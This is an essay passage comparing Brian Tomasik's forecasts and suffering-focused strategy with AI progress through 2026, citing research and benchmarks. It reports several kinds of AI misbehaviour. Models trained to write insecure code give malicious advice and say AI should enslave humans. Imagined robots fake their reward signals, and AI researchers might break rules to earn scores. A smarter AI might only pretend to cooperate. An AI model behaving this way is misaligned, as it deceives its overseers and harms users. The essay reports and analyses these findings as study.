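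Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but that people choosing a broader strategy should not, because their choices might affect how likely it is. They advised pushing for a slow takeoff whenever possible. Preparing for a fast takeoff can conflict with making one less likely. For example, AI modeled on the brain may be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff, but that may also make it worse at improving itself, and so make a fast takeoff less likely.

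Tomasik called the argument for focusing on hard takeoffs reasonable, but replied that such takeoffs might be too improbable to justify that focus. He found takeoffs lasting months, days or hours "pretty improbable" and thought the best focus might be on human-level AI taking over within a few years. He also thought that early efforts to shape a soft takeoff could have lasting effects, whereas Bostrom had argued that better solutions would make most preparations for a slow takeoff obsolete. As examples of lasting effects, Tomasik noted that images from the *Terminator* films still influence media coverage of AI and that some mathematical results remain useful permanently.

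More generally, he replied that studying the likely future helps with all other work, including work on politics, values and other technologies, whereas a detailed plan for a scenario with a 1% chance is mostly useful if that scenario happens. He also thought it more important to learn which futures are possible than to refine estimates of how much is at stake in each. He wrote that medieval philosophers would have gained little by comparing ways to glorify God, and more by asking whether God existed. This seems a good reason to keep some people working on the general picture, but it is less helpful to someone who already has a rough probability and has to choose a project this year.

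In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering, has since argued against the assumption that high stakes favor focusing on fast and concentrated scenarios. Values could also become permanently fixed in a slow takeoff, where efforts to influence them may have a better chance of success. Influencing the one system that will take over requires guessing in advance which system that will be, whereas laws, institutions and social norms affect many systems at once. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* challenges a related argument, that work matters most if human-level AI arrives soon. More time would let people build up resources and improve their understanding before the critical period, so knowing which scenario is neglected is not enough to determine where their effort does the most good.

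### Which projects to choose

Tomasik scored possible projects out of ten for their value to people who want to reduce suffering. He gave ten to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and listed its drawbacks as "None. :)". He also gave ten to AI safety work aimed specifically at avoiding huge amounts of suffering, such as the fail-safe designs.

Ordinary work on controlling AI and giving it the right values received only four. Tomasik thought controlled AI was more likely good than bad, but that it might increase suffering. He also expected the field to attract massive investment because almost everyone has a reason to care about it. Research on the economics and politics of a takeoff received three.

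Tomasik gave three projects two points each. One was to promote agreement on AI values, for example through "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik thought this was a fine ideal but very hard to achieve. Another was to influence the morals of whoever is likely to control AI, which he thought less cooperative because each group would be pushing its own values. The third was to make the arrival of brain emulations safer. He was more confident that this would reduce suffering than that AI control would, since emulations would have human motives and would usually want to colonize space. But he thought other kinds of AI would probably come first.

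Tomasik ranked promoting a singleton last, giving it one point. Helping the leading project move faster could worsen an arms race, and he thought it was far too early to know who would lead.

Tomasik recommended a mixture of work on suffering and support for AI safety, even though these scores, taken literally, would rule out ordinary safety work. He would work mainly on questions specific to suffering and direct donations to AI safety when good opportunities came up. Many talented people were already working on safety, far fewer on suffering in the far future, and many value systems could support safety work.

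Tomasik advised against confronting AI developers, whom he called "the allies we need most at this stage." Most of them did not want uncontrolled AI either. He would not lobby for restrictions on their research in the short term or otherwise try to slow it, even though he thought slower progress would probably be beneficial. He most wanted to avoid an arms race, and warned that talking too much about AI with military leaders might help start one. He acknowledged that developers themselves might eventually want governments to impose limits.

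This advice depended on having enough time. Tomasik allowed five to ten years to decide whether controlled AI was desirable, another five to ten to build relationships with researchers, and ten to twenty to win more safety funding, though the stages could overlap. He also believed that no project was likely to produce anything dangerous in the next decade or two, and the case for patience with developers is much weaker without that belief.

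### Suffering-focused strategy after the essay

Other researchers named the general problem "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) observes that futures in which humans go extinct may differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, which is the point behind Tomasik's first column. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argued that advanced AI would probably be better than humans at preserving itself and its goals. Influencing those goals early could therefore have lasting effects.

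In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that s-risks were comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, and that many value systems have an interest in preventing them. This shared interest makes cooperation easier than it would be if only negative utilitarians cared about s-risks. They also thought superintelligent AI could help prevent such outcomes as well as cause them.

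The question Tomasik wanted to settle within ten years remained open. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) wrote that no clear consensus had emerged on whether a human-controlled future would be better or worse for suffering, and cited Tomasik's 52% estimate as an example. He used this uncertainty to criticize the case for pausing AI development, which often treats human control as good and loss of control as bad. He thought it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would help, and expected suffering reducers to do more good elsewhere, for example by working on worst-case AI safety, but he did not oppose campaigning for a pause.

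Vinding considers it roughly as urgent to avoid horrific human-controlled outcomes as horrific AI-controlled ones. A superintelligent AI could cause suffering on a far larger scale than humans ever have, but so could humans who controlled one. The AI's power is therefore a reason to prioritize avoiding AI-controlled outcomes only if humans would use the same power better. Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, doubt that humans would necessarily do so. They argue that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make today's moral blind spots permanent.

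The Center on Long-Term Risk, which Tomasik helped found, now spends most of its effort on two narrower problems. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on harmful "personas" in language models and on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs. Neither problem is prominent in Tomasik's estimates. Sadists account for only 15 of his units, and conflict between AIs has no row, though he mentions it when discussing singletons.

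The persona research grew out of an experiment that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarizes. Researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. In later tests, some models gave such answers up to half the time. This looks more like Tomasik's near miss than like a paperclip maximizer, because spite and cruelty are recognizably human failings.

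One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, is to ask for the unwanted trait during training and then remove the request. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced the broad misbehavior that followed narrow training. By mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

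Its other program studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs on the brink of war might both commit to dividing the disputed resources as the war would have divided them, which would spare both sides the damage of fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda stresses that the sides would not have to agree on what is fair. But when a breakdown in bargaining does less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more. AIs or their owners might also make early commitments that rule out such arrangements.

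In February 2026 the group held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make these arrangements more likely, and in April it published a research agenda. It has begun testing whether existing models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out such arrangements, but says the work is held back because it has very little staff time.

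## How his expectations compare with AI progress up to 2026

Tomasik's advice to suffering reducers assumed that they had decades to work with. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years and that his median estimate was about 90 years. The passage is undated, but counting from 2014, the 50 years end in 2064 and his median falls around 2104.

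He hedged these figures heavily. His estimates of how long a programming task would take were often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes by a factor of four or ten, and he expected AI forecasts to be no better. Allowing for an error of a factor of four either way, his median estimate of 90 years becomes a range of about 22 to 360 years, with the earliest date at the end of 2036. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, his median will have been too long by a factor of nearly six. He also deliberately favored later dates because developers underestimate how long projects take and journalists prefer bold predictions.

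### Two imagined futures

Tomasik wrote two year-by-year stories about the coming century. He meant the first to provoke thought and expected most of it to be wrong. In it, armies drive progress, and the major powers start investing heavily in general AI around 2040. By 2065 they have mammal-like robots that learn basic tasks through rewards. Many of the robots learn to fake their own reward signals, so the armies build several AIs of similar ability to monitor one another. China defeats the United States in a robot war in 2085, and by 2100 the world moves too fast for people to take part.

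The second story starts with consumer software. Digital assistants predict their owners' wishes accurately by 2035, match human personal assistants at most tasks by 2065, and are nearly copies of their owners by 2095. By 2110 they run most of the world.

| Expectation | His date or probability | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Median about 2104; a surprise before 2064 | Ahead of experts at some research tasks, behind them at others |
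| Assistants that match human ones at most tasks | 2065, in a story | Agents do much of this work on a computer, less reliably |
| Mammal-like military robots | 2065, in a story | Many drones, but nothing with a mammal's range of skills |
| A government builds the first human-level AI | 62% | Private companies lead |
| AI safety is a mainstream political topic | Perhaps 25 to 50 years away | Governments took it up by 2023 |

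Tomasik himself criticized the first story for leaving out AI that businesses develop for profit. This was a good criticism because commercial software came first, roughly four decades ahead of the second story's schedule.

### Deep learning, tools and agents

Tomasik's dates were late largely because he doubted scaling, the method that worked. He expected deep learning to remain a big part of AI, but he thought AI still largely lacked general common sense and the ability to plan in a complex world. He didn't think "scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something" could supply these abilities. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expected at least half a dozen more major breakthroughs before human-level AI. Tomasik considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the closest existing approach to general intelligence. Because businesses hardly used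 it, he thought Google was many decades away from even a mammal-level AI.

One of his footnotes shows where this reasoning went wrong. In it, he imagines a program that has to answer questions in a way a human judge finds funny, choosing its answer one letter at a time. The program would print gibberish and almost never earn a reward. Its designers could limit it to dictionary words and teach it which words tend to follow which, but Tomasik thought this would turn a general problem into a narrow one by supplying the knowledge in advance. He also doubted that anyone could find a judge patient enough to give so much feedback, or model a person's sense of humor well enough to simulate the judge.

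Developers built general-purpose language models in much this way. They first train a model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, often with a second model that imitates human judgments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Tomasik identified the right components, but he missed that predicting enough text gives a program broad knowledge, so reinforcement learning no longer has to start with a program that produces gibberish.

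In a November 2015 update, he wrote that he increasingly expected AI to be "slow, incremental, and more like the Internet than like unified artificial agents". He thought people would have vastly more powerful software tools long before they had competent autonomous agents, because common sense is much harder to build than a specialized tool. He got the order right, but the gap was short. Chatbots that mostly answered questions became popular at the end of 2022, and within about three years the same kind of model was carrying out long projects by itself.

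The best evidence that these agents can plan comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as how to choose training data. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on a single high-end chip. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time over five days. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching comparable scores with less than half the chip time, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

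These problems suit machines because each can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also found that a strong model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck, whereas the best human researchers did so from the start.

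Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked them to choose between two AI safety proposals at a time. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take but much weaker at turning them into concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model would score lower for a good idea that people had overlooked.

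Still, the results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI would remain a mere tool for decades. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. In October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a site that publishes independent tests, reported that a group of Claude agents had found two candidates for a magnetic semiconductor that works at room temperature.

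### Robots

Tomasik expected a wide range of animal-like and even plant-like robots to appear in the decades before human-level AI. He thought these robots would gradually become more sophisticated, and that AI would become a topic of dinner-table conversation once they were about as intelligent as birds and mammals. It became one because of chatbots, which have no bodies, rather than robots.

AI advanced much further in language and mathematics than in physical skill. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. Tomasik allowed for some unevenness, noting that robots could combine abilities in a different order from evolution and that the chess computer Deep Blue was in some ways less capable than a blade of grass. But he still generally expected AI to progress from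 the abilities of simpler animals to those of more intelligent ones, with abstract thought coming near the end.

Physical machines have improved roughly as he described. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas the company has prepared for. Humanoid robots can walk, dance and carry boxes, and several companies have tried them in warehouses and factories, yet they seem far from a mammal's all-round competence. In his first story, almost every country owns military drones by 2024, and some countries let them act alone after receiving instructions, which is close to what happened. Russia and Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers since 2022, and although people pilot many of them, some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

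### Companies and governments

In a table on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gave a 62% probability to a government building the first human-level AI. This estimate reflects the AI industry he knew. He thought most of the leaders worked in universities, and he doubted that companies would want to develop highly autonomous AI, because the research might take too long to pay off. He made a partial exception for Google. He also thought governments might take over completely if people began to panic.

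The payoff came much sooner than he feared. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Companies could therefore pay for research that Tomasik expected to need public money. His forecast could still come true if a government took over a leading company before that company reached human-level AI, but no government is ahead of the companies now.

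Tomasik expected AI safety to become a mainstream political topic, comparable to nuclear security, in perhaps 25 to 50 years. In February 2015 he acknowledged that publicity had come far sooner than he had imagined, after Bostrom's book and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was calling for coordination to slow the most advanced AI development, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

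Politicians paid attention to AI sooner than Tomasik expected, but AI progress outpaced his expectations by even more, so the early attention does not mean that society had the long preparation he hoped for. His table gives a 67% probability that, at least ten years before human-level AI, the debate about its risks would be as mainstream as the debate about global warming was in 2015. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the debate had to reach that level by 2020, and it almost certainly did not.

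### How soft the takeoff looks

Much of the record fits a soft takeoff. Progress has come through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and several companies' models perform at similar levels. On an index of practical tasks that Vals AI published in October 2026, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 69%, 67% and 63%. Models from Meta, Xiaomi and SpaceX's AI business scored between 55% and 58%. The best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leaders by some months.

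Tomasik also expected developers to teach AIs values roughly as people teach children, with many examples and rewards for good behavior. He thought they should start while the systems were still well below human intelligence, since a smarter AI might only pretend to cooperate. Today's training resembles this and has some of the same problems. Jaffe and Sherburn had to check whether their AI researchers had earned scores by breaking the rules, a milder version of what the reward-faking robots of 2065 do. They used another AI to check and confirmed by hand what it flagged. None of the final submissions from the newest models broke the rules, and they credit this partly to careful instructions.

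His reasons for expecting the takeoff to be slow have held up less well. Tomasik thought that data usually mattered more than algorithms, and that hardware, which grows steadily, limited how much data anyone could use. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so most of these much more capable Claude models used at most about five times as much computing power as GPT-4.

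This weakens the idea that scarce hardware forces AI to advance slowly. But hardware still matters. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the figure covers only the training of each finished model, not the experiments that led to it. A small team with a clever idea would struggle to run those experiments, so the friend who changed Tomasik's mind was probably right about small teams.

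Several measures also suggest that progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and later about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly raise the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

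Jaffe and Sherburn found an even sharper change. The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach a good answer, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, kept doubling about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 submissions by originality. Most of those from the stronger runs combined or adapted published methods, and none contained a truly new component. None of the human submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive.

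Some of the apparent acceleration in AI revenue comes from faster-growing companies making up more of the total. When Todd wrote, he put revenue growth in 2026 at eightfold a year, well above the year before. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company has nine times the revenue of another and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year respectively, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has accelerated.

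The strongest challenge is to Tomasik's expectation that each useful step toward general AI would become a product, so that the rest of society could keep up. The charts that Kaplan published include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above the best one on sale. OpenAI also had an unreleased model that month.

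When research efficiency was doubling every 14 months, a four-month lead would have made a company's AI about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency doubles every three months, the same lead makes it about 2.5 times as efficient. At least two companies have unreleased models, so they may not be far ahead of one another, but they may be well ahead of everyone else.

Companies also guard their methods. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did so because the details could help other developers move faster. Tomasik had imagined governments keeping advances secret in this way, but commercial rivalry can also lead companies to do so.

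Still, the companies share some information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the reinforcement stage. He proposed that companies agree on limits on loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in reply. He warned against letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit. One difficulty is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Tomasik hoped that a slower takeoff would leave time for agreements of this kind, but it is unclear whether the current takeoff will.

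### A normal technology or an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view close to Tomasik's 2015 update. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of changing how people and organizations work. Even if methods improve quickly, they expect the economic effects to take decades, and they expect much human work to shift toward supervising AI. Tomasik similarly thought that automation would create more and more jobs in building and maintaining it.

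This view can explain why impressive test results do not transform everything at once. For example, a commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote that faster coding let their team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before. The view is less convincing about AI research itself, where the people who invent the methods are the first to use them and don't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

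*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, focuses on that exception. In it, one American company, a few months ahead of its rivals, automates its own research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's later estimates are less abrupt. Jaffe and Sherburn ran his group's forecasting model with his August 2026 figures, and the median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. In 51% of the simulations, better research judgment was enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With their own measurements, that share rose to 88% and the median moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that the parts of research judgment they did not test improve just as fast.

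Jaffe and Sherburn also tried an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when progress in algorithms would sustain itself without further growth in resources. Cunningham's group had estimated AI's effect on research at about 0.09 per point on an index of general capability, below the 0.154 it needed to exceed. They had not counted gains from choosing better experiments. With those included, and with AI running the whole laboratory, progress sustains itself across most of the range they consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, it does so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. An explosion in this model therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all of the research, which would also leave very few people able to steer it.
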